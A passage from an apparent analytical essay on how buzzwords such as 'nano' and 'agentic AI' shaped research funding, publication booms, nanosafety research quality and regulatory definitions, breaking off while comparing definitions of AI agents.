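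Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot fully separate these causes, but they think the growth has some scientific basis. In 2000 the prefixed words clustered around a few common ones, such as "nanostructure". By 2010 the vocabulary was more varied, which could mean that researchers needed names for different things or just that they enjoyed inventing names. In Advanced Science News' *What's in a Name?* (2011), a journal editor recalls having to reject "nanohedgehog", for a hedgehog-shaped nanostructure, and "nanocloudberries" before giving up.

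Milojević's analysis of 287,106 paper titles is better evidence that the subjects changed. "Carbon nanotube" first appeared in titles in 1992, and by 2004 it was in more than 1% of the titles in 30 of the 42 fields studied. Even this term was partly a new name for something already known, since two Soviet scientists had shown in 1952 that some carbon filaments were hollow. Single-walled tubes, however, were not discovered until 1993.

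Word counts make it hard to distinguish relabeling from a real change of subject. If a chemist replaces "fine particle" with "nanoparticle", the subject appears to change even if the work is the same. Words without the "nano" prefix are therefore more informative. "Theory", "energy" and "effect" became less common in titles after the 1980s, while "synthesis" was becoming more common in the 2000s. Relabeling work as nanotechnology would not explain those changes, which also fit Jones's impression that scientists had moved from testing theories to making things.

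*Impact of Nanotechnology on Chemistry* (Garcia Martinez and Mathur, 2012) reports that nanotechnology papers rose from 12% of papers in chemistry journals in 1996–1997 to 26% in 2006–2007. They made up more than half of the articles in *Chemistry of Materials* but only around 10% in organic, environmental and medicinal chemistry journals. Organic chemists could have used the word too, since their molecules are also about a nanometre across, so the low share in their journals suggests that the word was not purely decorative. But the share was 40% or more in *Macromolecules*, a journal of polymer science, where Jones sees much continuity with older work.

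Bennett and Sarewitz report that the number of papers with "nano" in the title rose from 378 in 1990 to 1,677 in 1991, which they attribute mainly to growing interest from federal funders. That explanation seems doubtful, because the NSF began its first dedicated programme in 1991, with about $6 million, and a new grant rarely leads to a published paper in the same year. Milojević points out that databases often lack abstracts for papers published before 1991, so searches that look beyond titles will find too few early papers. Bennett and Sarewitz describe theirs as a count of titles, which should avoid this problem, but a fourfold jump in exactly that year is suspicious. The missing abstracts could also lower the baseline in other studies of the prefix.

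### Bandwagons need tools

People may also crowd into a field because it has become easy to work in. Fujimura (1988), in *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research*, describes how this happened in American cancer research around 1980. A scientific bandwagon forms when many scientists, laboratories and funders commit their resources to the same approach to a problem. Fujimura argues that this one formed because they were offered a package that combined a theory with the methods for testing it.

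The theory was that cancer begins when certain normal genes turn into cancer genes, or oncogenes. The methods were new techniques for cutting, copying and reading DNA, which only specialists could use at first. Then the inventors wrote down the procedures, companies sold the ingredients by post, and machines took over some of the steps. A laboratory manual of "recipes" appeared in 1982. A newcomer could now find a protein, copy its gene and read the sequence, and each step was likely to produce a publishable result. Young researchers needed such results quickly to win grants and keep their jobs.

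Fujimura argues that by 1984, researchers were joining mainly because so many others had. One graduate student switched from immunology after a professor told him, "There's the funding, go for it."

The National Institutes of Health spent $5.5 million on 54 oncogene projects in 1983 and $103.2 million on 648 projects in 1987. Some of this growth may come from how projects were classified, because the agency had no category for oncogenes before 1983 and officials may have taken time to apply the new one consistently. Spending on genetic manipulation in cancer research also grew, from $16.3 million in 1977 to $194.4 million in 1987.

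Although the tools persuaded the scientists who had to do the research, the word "oncogene" helped to persuade people who could not judge it. Vincent DeVita, the director of the National Cancer Institute, told Fujimura that members of Congress fell asleep if he tried to explain molecular genetics, but paid attention when he told them that they had cancer genes inside them, so he talked about oncogenes.

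Fujimura leaves open whether other bandwagons work this way. Nanotechnology partly fits this pattern. New microscopes let scientists see and move atoms, and Binnig and Rohrer helped academic laboratories set up their own. But the field had no single theory that a newcomer could use to choose the next experiment, and McCray writes that getting the microscope to work properly was still something of a black art. AI agents may fit better, since a researcher can connect an existing language model to tools and start running tests.

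Bennett and Sarewitz found that scholars who study the social effects of science published almost nothing on nanotechnology in the 1990s and took up the subject only when federal money became available, in about 2001. Better microscopes do not explain this timing, because these scholars did not need instruments for their work. However, public alarm about the technology rose at about the same time, after *Wired* published a widely discussed warning in 2000, so money was not the only attraction.

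### Testimony and measurement

The evidence that the name changed more than the content is almost all testimony. Drexler, Ratner and Jones describe old work under a new name, and Bennett and Sarewitz say that opportunistic relabeling "almost certainly" explains part of the trend. None of them estimates how much. The measurements show that the topics changed substantially over the same years. This condition therefore probably fails for nanotechnology as a whole, although it may well hold for particular laboratories and some branches of chemistry.

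There is better evidence that people responded to the name. Institutes renamed themselves and publishers founded journals, both of which can be checked. The number of NSF grants with "nano" in the title rose from the low tens around 1990 to almost 600 in 2003. But the name and the money arrived together, and applicants to a nanotechnology programme will naturally put the word in their titles. Britain's experience after 1986 suggests that the word had little effect without a large budget. None of these studies compared identical proposals with and without "nano".

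The hardest question to settle is whether the result was worse. A writer in The New Atlantis objected that no federal research money had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, or even to the exploratory experiments the National Research Council called for in 2006. Jones thinks the initiative probably did fund some related work on moving single atoms, which has proved harder and less useful than people expected. It is also unclear whether Drexler would have received more if nobody had broadened the definition. The Congressional Research Service lists other complaints, including that the scale of public investment might distort decisions better left to the market and that the government was too slow to deal with the risks, but these are also critics' opinions.

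In the oncogene case, the field that lost money was chemotherapy research, which the National Cancer Institute had cut by about 30% in six years. The institute expected little or no increase in its budget, so money for oncogenes had to come from elsewhere in it. DeVita defended the cut on scientific grounds, saying some of the work was no longer needed. Calling the cut a harm would require showing that the lost research would have done more for patients than the research that replaced it.

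## Nanosafety: what became of safety research built on a label

Governments spent some of their nanotechnology funding on research into the technology's dangers. Researchers in this field, called nanosafety or nanotoxicology, study whether engineered nanomaterials (manufactured particles, fibres or plates on the scale of nanometres) harm people or the environment. Nanosafety is the closest historical parallel to safety research on AI agents, because it too grew up around a fashionable word.

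Only a couple of hundred papers on nanosafety appeared before 2000, and more than 10,000 appeared after that. In *Nanosafety Research* (2014), Harald Krug of the Swiss research institute Empa asked what these papers had established about human health. He concluded that most of them contained no clear statement about safety. Half of the literature was less than about three years old at the time.

### How Krug sorted the papers

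Krug meant to apply the strict criteria of DaNa, a project that explains nanomaterials to the public online. Checking thousands of papers this way would have taken years, so he used a coarser filter and dropped any study that gave no information about the dimensions of its particles. He then took up narrower questions. For example, he began with 204 papers on whether nanomaterials enter the body through the gut, selected 116 and judged 67 of them relevant.

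Krug called a study "good quality" if it met DaNa's criteria or if its journal had an impact factor above 6, meaning that its articles are cited often. The second test is weak, since a much-cited journal can publish a badly controlled experiment. Krug says that his review gives no real indication of the quality of the studies as a whole, and he relies on two other teams for that.

In 2012, Hristozov's group checked papers against its own criteria for use in risk assessment. Only 32% of 302 papers on titanium dioxide, a white pigment in paint and sunscreen, met the criteria, as did 13% of 279 papers on zinc oxide, another sunscreen ingredient. Another team, DaNa, rejected up to 90% of the papers it reviewed, depending on the material and the subject. Stricter or looser criteria would have changed all three figures. Researchers could still learn from the papers that passed, including almost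 100 on titanium dioxide.

### What was wrong with the experiments

To assess a risk, a toxicologist needs to know what the animals or cells received, how the effect changed with the dose, and whether people are likely to encounter such a dose. Krug found that many papers did not properly establish what the animals or cells received. Researchers relied on the manufacturer's description of a powder without checking it, and sometimes the stated particle sizes were wrong. Few reported checking for contamination. Some samples contained endotoxins, bacterial substances that cause inflammation by themselves, and the researchers wrongly attributed the inflammation to the particles.

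Studies often used very high doses. Krug found 16 papers on whether swallowed nanomaterials spread through the body and cause effects elsewhere. More than half used between 1 and 5 grams per kilogram of the animal's weight. For a 70-kilogram person, the top of that range would be 350 grams of powder. In laboratory dishes, too much material can bury the cells and cut off their oxygen and nutrients. In one experiment, a 500-nanometre layer of particles covered the cells, so any harm might have come from the burial.

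Missing controls made such mistakes hard to spot. Fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms, had seemed to cause a harmful chemical reaction called oxidative stress in aquatic organisms. Krug and his colleagues traced the effect to peroxides that form as the solvent, tetrahydrofuran, ages. A control group given only the aged solvent would have shown this.

Even careful studies were hard to combine because laboratories used different cells, methods of dispersing the particles and measures of harm, and most followed no standard procedure. When two papers reported different results, readers often could not tell whether the materials differed or only the methods did.

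Krug adds that most of the studies investigated mechanisms. Their high doses could help explain how a particle damages a cell, which is a legitimate question, but could not show how much of the material is dangerous. The papers rarely acknowledged this limit, and many described their results as relevant to toxicology anyway. In an interview with Chemistry World, Krug also blamed the pressure to publish, which leads researchers to look for an effect and leave studies that find none unpublished.

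### Ordinary dust or something new

The field's central question is whether nanomaterials' small size causes harm beyond what larger particles would cause. Krug examined this most closely for the lungs, using 317 studies. In some, animals inhaled the particles for hours at a time. In others, researchers put a suspension of particles directly into the airways, which is cheaper but can easily deliver more than the lungs can clear.

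Most of the materials acted like ordinary fine dust, causing inflammation that appeared within about a week and subsided if exposure stopped. Krug found no sign of an effect specific to the nanoscale. The main exception was long, rigid bundles of carbon nanotubes, which caused chronic inflammation that might eventually lead to tumours, much as asbestos does. Length and stiffness seem to matter here, so even this exception is poor evidence that small size alone is dangerous.

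Other apparent nano effects had simpler explanations. Silver, zinc oxide and copper oxide can dissolve in body fluids, and the toxicity then comes from the dissolved metal, an effect toxicologists already knew about. Of 116 relevant papers on uptake through the lungs, nine described effects elsewhere in the body. One was a review, and Krug found only one of the other eight convincing. It showed that only 0.002% of the dose of nanotubes had passed from the lungs into the rest of the body.

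This result calls for caution because flawed studies are weak evidence for the absence of a special effect, just as they are for its presence. Most of the lung experiments were short, and there were no studies of exposed workers or the public, so Krug says nobody can make reliable claims about long-term effects. The German chemical industry's association also paid for the analysis of his database, although German and Swiss government bodies supported the work too. Still, if researchers mostly published harmful effects, a strong short-term nano effect in the lungs should have been easy to find.

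Other researchers interpret the evidence differently. *Where Are We Heading in Nanotechnology Environmental Health and Safety* (*ACS Nano*, 2015) describes a body of experiments indicating that hazards are possible. *Hazard and risk assessment strategies for nanoparticle exposures* (2018), a review of ten years of research, reports that early lung studies suggested that very small particles were more toxic than larger ones of similar chemistry. But it concludes that researchers had still not adequately answered the question.

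These positions are closer than they look. A gram of small particles has more surface than a gram of large ones, so it could do more damage by the same mechanism. Size would then matter, but nothing new would happen at 100 nanometres, the usual upper limit for a nanomaterial. The dispute over how to define "nanomaterial" was about whether anything new happens at that size.

### Maynard's argument and Stamm's reply

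Andrew Maynard, then director of the Risk Science Center at the University of Michigan, had once been a strong supporter of a legal definition of nanomaterials. By 2011 he had changed his mind. He gave his reasons in April in Nanowerk's *Why we don't need a regulatory definition for nanomaterials* (2011), and in July in an article in *Nature*, which the Thai research centre NANOTEC's *Don’t Define Nanomaterials* summarizes. The argument runs roughly as follows:

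1. Special rules for a material should rest on evidence about the harm it could do.
2. Size affects harm, but it does so from tens of micrometres down to nanometres, through different mechanisms at different sizes. No general rule begins at the nanoscale.
3. Shape, porosity, surface area and chemistry also affect harm. The point at which a material begins to behave unusually depends on the material and the context.
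4. A definition based on one range of sizes will therefore miss much of what matters for risk.

Maynard wanted regulators to use a list of nine or ten attributes instead, including size and surface area. Certain values of each would trigger action, and regulators could change these values as evidence accumulated. He admitted that this would take a lot of work but thought an expert panel knew enough to begin.

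Hermann Stamm of the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, replied in *Nature* in August. According to NANOTEC's *Risk Factors*, he accepted that nanomaterials vary widely. But he in effect rejected the first premise. He wrote that a definition should "identify a general class of materials for attention — whether they are benign or hazardous". He argued that size was the best basis for a broad class because all these materials have nanoscale structures that modify their other properties. He also argued that companies needed a definition for labelling, and that regulators needed one to see where a safety assessment might be necessary. A Joint Research Centre report (2010) had already recommended size as the only defining property.

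Bergeson (2011), in *JRC-IHCP Argues for Definition of Engineered Nanomaterials*, sets the two texts side by side. Both men expected the rules to change with the evidence and counted size among the things to measure, but they disagreed about the purpose of the word "nanomaterial". If companies only have to measure powders and report the results under that label, including harmless powders adds some paperwork, but the same definition misleads shoppers and legislators if they read the word as a warning.

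Stamm's reply deals better with harmless materials inside the class than with dangerous ones outside it. A powder of 150-nanometre particles gets no special attention under a 100-nanometre limit, even if its chemistry makes it more harmful than a powder within the limit. General chemicals law still applies to it, which reduces the danger. Maynard's list could cover such a powder, but only after somebody had worked out which attributes mattered and how to measure them.

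Officials who write rules for AI agents have a similar choice. They can regulate whatever meets a definition of "agent", or they can list attributes that trigger scrutiny, such as the power to spend money or delete files. The list would still work if companies changed their vocabulary, but officials would need to know in advance which powers are dangerous.

### The European definition

The European Commission chose a definition like the one Stamm wanted. Its *Commission Recommendation of 18 October 2011 on the definition of nanomaterial* (2011) defines a nanomaterial as a material in which at least half of the particles, by number, measure between 1 and 100 nanometres in one or more dimensions. The material may be natural, manufactured or an accidental by-product. The definition is based on size "without regard to hazard or risk", and the text states that no scientific evidence supports the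 100-nanometre upper limit.

Because the definition counts particles by number, a powder can qualify as a nanomaterial even when larger particles make up almost all of its weight. A powder with equal numbers of round particles 50 and 500 nanometres wide qualifies, although the small ones make up only about 0.1% of the weight, since each large particle weighs a thousand times as much. Krug complained that it was practically impossible to sell a powder that fell outside the definition, and he used a different one for his review. The Commission's scientific advisers had suggested a threshold of 0.15% of the particles, but the Commission raised it to half because so many common materials would have qualified.

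The Commission promised to review the definition by December 2014. The review ran from 2013 to 2021 and led to the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 10 June 2022 on the definition of nanomaterial* (2022). The new definition kept the range of 1 to 100 nanometres and still did not include hazard as a criterion. The main changes clarified which materials it covers. Only solid particles now count, which excludes droplets, and the material must consist mainly of particles. The definition also kept the threshold of half the particles, as the summary in the Swiss Federal Office of Public Health's *Nanomaterials* shows, and the powder in the example would still qualify.

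After eleven years of evidence and argument, the basic idea of the definition was thus unchanged, and neither side was satisfied. The French health and safety agency ANSES (2023) called the new version too restrictive, partly because it leaves out lipid particles designed to carry medicines. Like Stamm, the agency wanted to define a broad class by dimensions first and set rules based on hazard later. The 2018 review of nanosafety research had sided with Maynard, calling the earlier European definition arbitrary and of little significance for health.

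Europe did not settle on one meaning either. The cosmetics rules cover only intentionally made materials that are insoluble or persist in the body. The food labelling rules also cover only intentionally made materials, but these need not be insoluble. Fine engine soot can therefore be a nanomaterial under the Commission's general definition but not under either set of rules. In 2025 REACH, the main European law on chemicals, still used the 2011 definition.

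The category still has practical consequences. Since 2020, companies that make or import at least a tonne a year of a substance in nanoscale form have had to meet specific registration requirements under REACH. Cosmetics companies must notify the European Commission before they sell products containing nanomaterials. A deal described in the European Parliament's *Chemicals* keeps this duty but drops the requirement to give six months' notice. Parliament approved the legislation in October 2026, according to Premium Beauty News' *EU* (2026).

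### Slow progress on tests

Standards for testing nanomaterials have slowly improved since Krug's review. In 2017 Germany started the Malta Initiative, in which European governments work together to adapt the OECD's chemical test guidelines to nanomaterials. The Commission paid for scientific support, but the Dutch public health institute RIVM (2024) reported that it was unclear how anyone would meet future needs without funding. The Malta Initiative (2024) listed test methods that were still needed and that no OECD project covered.

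In June 2024, the European Chemicals Agency said that critical methods for assessing the hazards and risks of nanomaterials "are still missing" (quoted in Bergeson and Hutton, 2024, *ECHA Updates Report on Key Areas of Regulatory Challenge*). That was ten years after Krug's review and more than twenty after the rush of papers began.

Measuring particles, which everything else depends on, has gone better. The 2011 definition came with a warning that different ways of measuring size might give different results. The Joint Research Centre's *Two certified reference materials for more reliable nanomaterial testing* (2025) announced two powders, titanium dioxide and barium sulfate, that laboratories can use to check their measurements. The centre had already produced reference particles suspended in liquid. Laboratories that use such materials should no longer have to rely on the particle size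 stated by the manufacturer.

Nanosafety has also moved closer to ordinary toxicology. The field keeps its special label, but it has mostly addressed its problems by applying the standards already used for other chemicals. An OECD recommendation, last amended in October 2023, calls on governments to use their existing rules for chemicals, with tests adapted where nanomaterials need it. Krug had asked for much the same thing.

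### How much of the damage did the label cause?

Krug says that European and national funding programmes were, in principle, responsible for the rapid rise in publications. He also co-wrote *Engineered nanomaterials and human health* (Gubala, Johnston and colleagues, 2018), which says that "nano" became the fashion because of generous public funding. The label had attracted that funding, so it probably contributed to the growth in publications.

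But such fast growth would have caused trouble even if the money had been for "fine particle safety". Krug told Chemistry World that many European toxicology institutes had closed before the money arrived and that there were too few well-trained young researchers. Chemists, physicists and others could make or buy the particles and begin testing, and Krug found that papers often had no toxicologist among their authors.

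Weak standards are an even older problem. In 1973 the toxicologist Henschler called for standard methods and quality control in toxicology laboratories, to make results comparable and reduce duplicated work. Krug quotes him at length because the complaint still applied. Toxicologists were describing the problem before the word "nanotechnology" existed, so the "nano" label cannot have created it.

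The label itself may still have done some damage by making old problems look new. Krug thinks researchers behaved as if nobody had faced these challenges before. Yet he also reports that most lung studies discussed the similarity to fine dust, whose health effects scientists were already studying. Researchers in at least that part of the field knew about the older work, and many ignored its lessons about dosing anyway.

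A more convincing criticism is that the word grouped materials that had little in common. Krug complains that people throw all powders into the same "nanopot". Titanium dioxide works best in sunscreen as nanoparticles, but in paint and toothpaste as much larger particles, so a finding about one product may not apply to another. Gubala and colleagues say that whether a nanomaterial harms health depends on the material and its environment. The question of whether "nanomaterials" are safe therefore has no single answer, and a funding programme built around it invites studies whose results nobody can generalize.

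The argument that the label harmed research lacks a control, the same fault Krug finds in other researchers' experiments. A useful comparison would apply Hristozov's criteria to papers from the same years on ordinary dusts or pesticides. If 80% of those papers passed, the nanosafety results would need an explanation specific to the nano boom. If only 30% did, the problem would lie in toxicology generally, and the label would explain little of it.

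The first condition for harm, that the name changed more than the content, holds for some materials. Industry had made titanium dioxide and silica with nanoscale particles for more than 50 years, and carbon black, a fine soot-like powder, since the 1920s. The condition holds less well for carbon nanotubes, a newer material in which the new research found a serious danger. Studies of uptake through the lungs examined nanotubes more often than any other material, so the field was not spending all its effort on old powders.

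Funders built programmes around the "nano" label, or at least around the category behind it, and legislators wrote it into law. The laws are weaker evidence of the label's influence than they seem, because they apply to any powder that meets the definition, whatever its seller calls it. Funding is more likely to have depended on the word, but there is no direct test of this, as with nanotechnology in general.

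The boom looks wasteful compared with a smaller number of well-designed studies, and it used a great many laboratory animals to test doses that were of little use to regulators. It may still have been better than having no label, since toxicology would probably have had less money and the warning about long nanotubes might have come later. Funders could also have kept the label and asked for better work. Germany's NanoCare project (2006 to 2009) did careful research under the same prefix, and Krug credits it with uncovering pitfalls in how laboratories disperse nanopowders. He wanted funders to refuse money to toxicology projects that did not characterize their materials, a condition they could have imposed from the start.

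## From software agents to "agentic AI": one vocabulary, two booms

The word "agent" is in its second boom, unlike "nanotechnology". In 1992 a British newspaper predicted that agent-based computing would probably be the next big advance in software, and the consulting firm Ovum later forecast that the agent industry would be worth about $3.5 billion by 2000. *Intelligent agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995) mentions both predictions as signs of how seriously people took the subject. The survey opens with three imagined scenes. In one, a personal assistant program sees an email about a paper you sent to a conference, correctly predicts that you will want to read the email at once, and starts comparing travel options before you ask. Wooldridge and Jennings did not claim that such software was imminent.

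People already used the word "agent" loosely in 1995, when Jennings noted in a paper that it covered everything from Microsoft's Tip Wizard, which gave advice to Excel users, to expert systems with thousands of lines of code. The computer scientist Carl Hewitt had remarked that the question "what is an agent?" embarrassed agent researchers just as "what is intelligence?" embarrassed the rest of AI.

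Wooldridge and Jennings responded by separating two meanings. In the weak sense, an agent is a system, usually a program, with four properties:

- Autonomy: it works without direct human intervention and has some control over its own actions and internal state.
- Social ability: it exchanges messages with other agents, and possibly with people.
- Reactivity: it perceives its surroundings and responds to changes in good time.
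- Pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuit of a goal.

The strong sense adds ideas that people normally apply to each other, such as belief, intention and obligation, but almost anything can qualify. Yoav Shoham, another agent researcher, pointed out that one could consistently describe a light switch as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. The description is useless because we already know how a switch works. Wooldridge and Jennings concluded that describing a system in terms of beliefs and desires is worthwhile only when it is too complex to explain mechanically, so whether it counts as an agent depends partly on how well the observer understands it.

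They thought the lack of an agreed definition hardly mattered if people were building useful things. But they warned that without some discussion, "agent" might become a "noise" term, open to abuse and misuse, and confuse researchers.

### Agent or program

Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, compared ten definitions of "agent" from universities and companies, including Apple and IBM, and suspected that each had grown out of the examples its writer had in mind. They used a payroll program, which nobody wanted to call an agent, as a test case. One textbook defined an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. If reading input counts as perceiving and producing output counts as acting, every program fits that definition, including payroll software.

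Franklin and Graesser's own definition has more requirements. An autonomous agent belongs to an environment, senses it and acts on it over time. It pursues its own agenda, and its actions affect what it senses later. The payroll program fails two of these requirements. Printing this month's payslips does not normally change what it reads next month, and the program stops after each run until someone starts it again. A thermostat qualifies, since turning on the heating changes the temperature it measures. Franklin and Graesser accepted this odd result, and admitted that their definition covers too many things to be useful without further requirements, such as the ability to learn or plan.

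In one of their examples, a spell checker that runs when you press a button is typically not an agent, but one that watches you type and corrects mistakes as you go might be. Both do the same task, so you can't tell from the name of a task whether the program that performs it is an agent.

### What the first boom left behind

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), founded in 1996, wrote standards to let agents from different developers communicate. In its agent communication language, every message performed a specific act, such as requesting or informing, and had formal conditions about the sender's beliefs and intentions. The JADE platform implemented these standards, and its agents could negotiate contracts and coordinate their work.

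Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2025) recount in *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* that the standards never caught on across the open web. The web favours simple requests that a server can answer without remembering earlier ones, but FIPA's agents held long conversations in which each message depended on the last. In an experiment called Agentcities, even agents that followed the standards could work together only after their developers had made extra agreements.

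A second project, the Semantic Web, began in 2001. Its founders wanted people to publish data with machine-readable labels, so that a simple agent could reason about what it found. Labelling was expensive and nobody had a business model to fund it. By 2006 Tim Berners-Lee, one of the founders, and his colleagues acknowledged that the idea was largely unrealized. Parts of it survive in less ambitious forms. By 2016, for example, more than 31% of web pages carried labels from a shared vocabulary called Schema.org.

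Petrova and colleagues think the main obstacle was that the agents could not reason well enough to do anything valuable, so nobody had much reason to adopt complicated standards for them. This explanation benefits from hindsight and suits a paper about how language models revived the idea, but it fits the history, as do the effort of labelling and the mismatch with the web. None of these explanations involves the word "agent", and a stricter definition would not have made labelling easier or the agents better at reasoning.

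Much of the research also continued after the excitement faded. Three series of meetings on agents merged into a single conference in 2002, and the field kept its own journal and scientific societies. In the late 2000s, researchers in a large European programme studied how software agents could negotiate, argue and decide whom to trust.

The first boom is therefore weak evidence that a loose word does harm. Calling the Tip Wizard an agent stretched the term, and some investors may have believed Ovum's bold forecast, but the forecast itself does not show that anyone relied on it. Wooldridge and Jennings warned of confusion, but their warning does not show that any damage occurred.

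### Counting the papers

Petrova and colleagues also measured how often researchers used each period's vocabulary. In a 2026 update of their paper, they searched OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly publications, and divided the number of matching papers from each year by the total number of computer science papers published that year.

| Search term | Period | Papers per 100,000 in computer science | Peak range across all search terms tried |
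|---|---|---|---|
| "FIPA ACL" or "agent communication language" | 2003 (peak) | 43.6 | 29.2 to 43.6 |
| "semantic web service" | 2008 (peak) | 142.5 | 84.9 to 161.8 |
| "agentic AI" | 2025 | 272.7 | |
| "agentic AI" | January to May 2026 | 806.6 | 679.7 to 1,444.0 |

The share of computer science papers using "agentic AI" almost tripled between 2025 and the first five months of 2026. It was then more than five times the peak share for semantic web services, but still under 1%.

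One of the paper's caveats is that OpenAlex lacks many conference papers from before 2002. Its count of computer science publications jumps from 154,000 in 2001 to 294,000 in 2002 as the coverage improves. Anyone who didn't allow for this would think that agent communication languages peaked in 1999. The reliable figures therefore start after most of the 1990s boom had passed, so they can't show how big it was.

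The 2026 figure divides five months of "agentic AI" papers by five months of all papers, so it is a fair share, but it could change by the end of the year. For example, a fashionable subject might look larger at first than it turns out to be if the database adds some kinds of publication faster than others. The phrase "agentic AI" also came into wide use only in late 2023. Earlier papers on language-model agents used other words, so a search for the phrase misses them and makes growth in this research look steeper than it was.

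A more basic problem with comparing the two periods is that the terms differ in breadth. An agent communication language is one component of a system with several agents, while "agentic AI" can describe the whole field. Suppose that in 2003 only one in ten papers about agents mentioned a communication language. The 43.6 papers per 100,000 would then imply 436 per 100,000 about agents, well above the figure for "agentic AI" in 2025. The one-in-ten share is invented, but any guess of that kind changes the ranking of the two booms. A fairer count would follow broad terms such as "intelligent agent" and "multi-agent system" over the whole period. Petrova and colleagues say that both terms attracted substantial interest for more than two decades.

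The additional search terms are more informative about the present. Two of them, "LLM agent" and "autonomous agent" combined with "LLM" (large language model), also reached their highest shares in 2026. Their use should have fallen if "agentic AI" were simply replacing them. But many papers probably contain more than one of these phrases. As with the "nano" prefix, the counts also cannot show whether the work itself is new.

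### Old concepts and new programs

The word "agentic" comes from psychology, where Albert Bandura used it in 1986 for people's capacity to act intentionally and control their lives. Vicent Botti, a Spanish researcher on agents, argues in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* that the new vocabulary mostly renames old concepts. He says "agentic AI" usually means what researchers have long called intelligent agents, and "multiagentic" systems are multi-agent systems. He calls language models a promising new wave, but wants people who build agents with them to use the existing terms and research on negotiation, trust and coordination.

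Botti is right about the concepts, since the four properties from 1995 describe today's agents quite well. But the technology has changed. The assistant that reads your email and looks up travel was fiction in 1995, while current programs can search the web, send emails and make appointments. The age of the idea therefore doesn't show that the name changed more than the content. A paper that repeats earlier work on coordination under the heading "agentic" would be a case of relabeling, but someone would have to count such papers to know how common they are.

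A new vocabulary could still do harm by hiding old results. Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee (2025) write in *AI Agents vs. Agentic AI* that the term "AI agent" first appeared in 1998. But Wooldridge and Jennings were already worried about overuse of "agent" in 1995, and Bent traces the word's use in AI to a paper from 1973. The error is minor, and Sapkota and colleagues do discuss older research on multi-agent systems. Petrova and colleagues, however, argue that the protocols Anthropic and Google introduced in 2024 and 2025 for connecting agents respond directly to the difficulties of earlier standards such as FIPA's, which would mean the lessons survived. But an engineer who had never heard of FIPA might also have chosen simple web standards, because engineers now use them for almost everything.

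Bent proposes keeping the word "agent" but restricting its use. A system must first meet Bent's three minimum requirements of lasting effects, planning and memory. An evaluator then rates it on five scales: interaction with its environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goals, and coherence over time. Each scale has a threshold, an intermediate and an advanced level. On the first scale, a factory robot that follows set routines ranks below a delivery robot that chooses actions to suit the situation, which in turn ranks below a system that invents new combinations of actions for unfamiliar problems.

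A safety researcher can learn more from five scores than from a single label, but the requirements for counting as an agent are still open to interpretation. A program that reads documents for ten hours and writes one report plans over many steps but changes very little in its surroundings. Whether it qualifies depends on what an evaluator accepts as a "meaningful" change.

### Does "agentic" mean several agents?

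Sapkota and colleagues instead define an AI agent as a single system that uses tools to carry out a well-defined task, such as filtering email or answering customers. In their taxonomy, agentic AI consists of several specialized agents that divide up a larger goal and coordinate their work. They say the distinction matters in practice because a team of agents needs different performance measures and safety protocols from a single agent.

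The difference between one agent and several matters for safety, but the choice of words is unfortunate. A single agent is not "agentic" under this taxonomy, although most people use the word as the adjective for "agent".

Several public bodies nevertheless use the words in this way. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, says in its *TechSonar Report 2025-2026* (2025) that most practical applications are individual agents for jobs such as code generation or customer service, and that these "cannot be considered Agentic AI". The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* calls the two terms closely related "but not interchangeable" and says that agentic AI generally refers to several coordinated agents. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency also describes agentic AI as a class of coordinated agents or systems.

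These bodies may not have reached their apparent consensus independently. The EDPS lists the paper by Sapkota and colleagues as further reading, and the French research institute Inria (2026) begins its review of definitions with theirs. Official documents were citing a taxonomy from May 2025 within about a year. People were responding at least to a definition, if not yet to the word itself.

Other official definitions don't fit the pattern. Darous compares several of them and finds general agreement that agentic AI involves several agents. Yet the definition from Spain's data protection authority begins "one or more agents". The French council CIANum doesn't distinguish between the two terms. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) says that connecting language models to other tools creates what the industry calls agentic AI.

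In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) compare eleven official and industry frameworks and object strongly to the multi-agent definition. They argue that a loop of tool calls and results makes a system agentic, however many models it contains. A single model in such a loop can do considerable damage if it has permission to change a live database, while several models that exchange messages but have no tools may be able to do very little.

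They attribute one of the multi-agent definitions to the European Commission, but it comes from a report by the StepUp StartUps Consortium, according to an announcement on the Commission's Futurium site. The Commission's own *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* is more cautious, saying that people "sometimes" use "agentic AI" for setups with several agents and that the relationship between the terms is still evolving.

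### Degrees of agency

Many researchers would rather measure agency than decide which systems have it. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whose textbook definition of an agent covers every program, called the notion "a tool for analyzing systems, not an absolute characterization". Franklin and Graesser agreed that the category's boundaries are unclear but proposed their definition anyway, hoping it would help researchers understand each other better.

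Several recent frameworks use scales. Bent describes two, each with four dimensions that include how independently a system acts and how well it handles complex, long-term goals. CIANum has five levels, from programs that follow fixed rules to workflows in which nobody intervenes between the request and the result. Darous explains that the AI company Hugging Face starts its scale where a model's output can direct a workflow. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) also grades agents by level, and its title shows that grading lets people oppose the top of a scale without opposing everything called an agent.

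Another proposal distinguishes how well a system can achieve complex goals with little supervision from how far the user has authorized it to act as a representative. Franklin and Graesser had noticed the same ambiguity in 1996, since an agent can be anyone who acts or someone who acts for another person with permission. In the shop with the broken kettles, a very capable program might have permission only to suggest refunds, while a crude one might have permission to pay them.

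Osmond and Jego call the idea of levels of autonomy a fallacy. They argue that a chatbot becomes an agent when somebody changes its structure by putting the model in a loop with tools, not when it works unsupervised. This criterion is useful because an inspector can look for the loop in the code.

But the inspector can't judge how worried to be just from knowing that a system runs a loop. Two refund programs might run the same loop, one with a $30 limit and a person who approves each payment, the other with access to the shop's bank account all night. Osmond and Jego themselves say that the potential for harm depends on the tools and permissions, and permissions come in degrees. The loop is a reasonable entry test, and the inspector could then use something like Bent's scales to grade the systems that pass.

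### Four systems and five definitions

Applying the definitions to the same four systems shows where they disagree.

- A chatbot with search answers questions. It can look things up on the web, but it cannot change anything there.
- A fixed refund workflow follows steps that programmers have set. A model reads the complaint and classifies it, the program checks the returns policy, and a refund goes out if the rules allow it.
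- A coding agent receives a bug report. One model reads the files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again until they pass.
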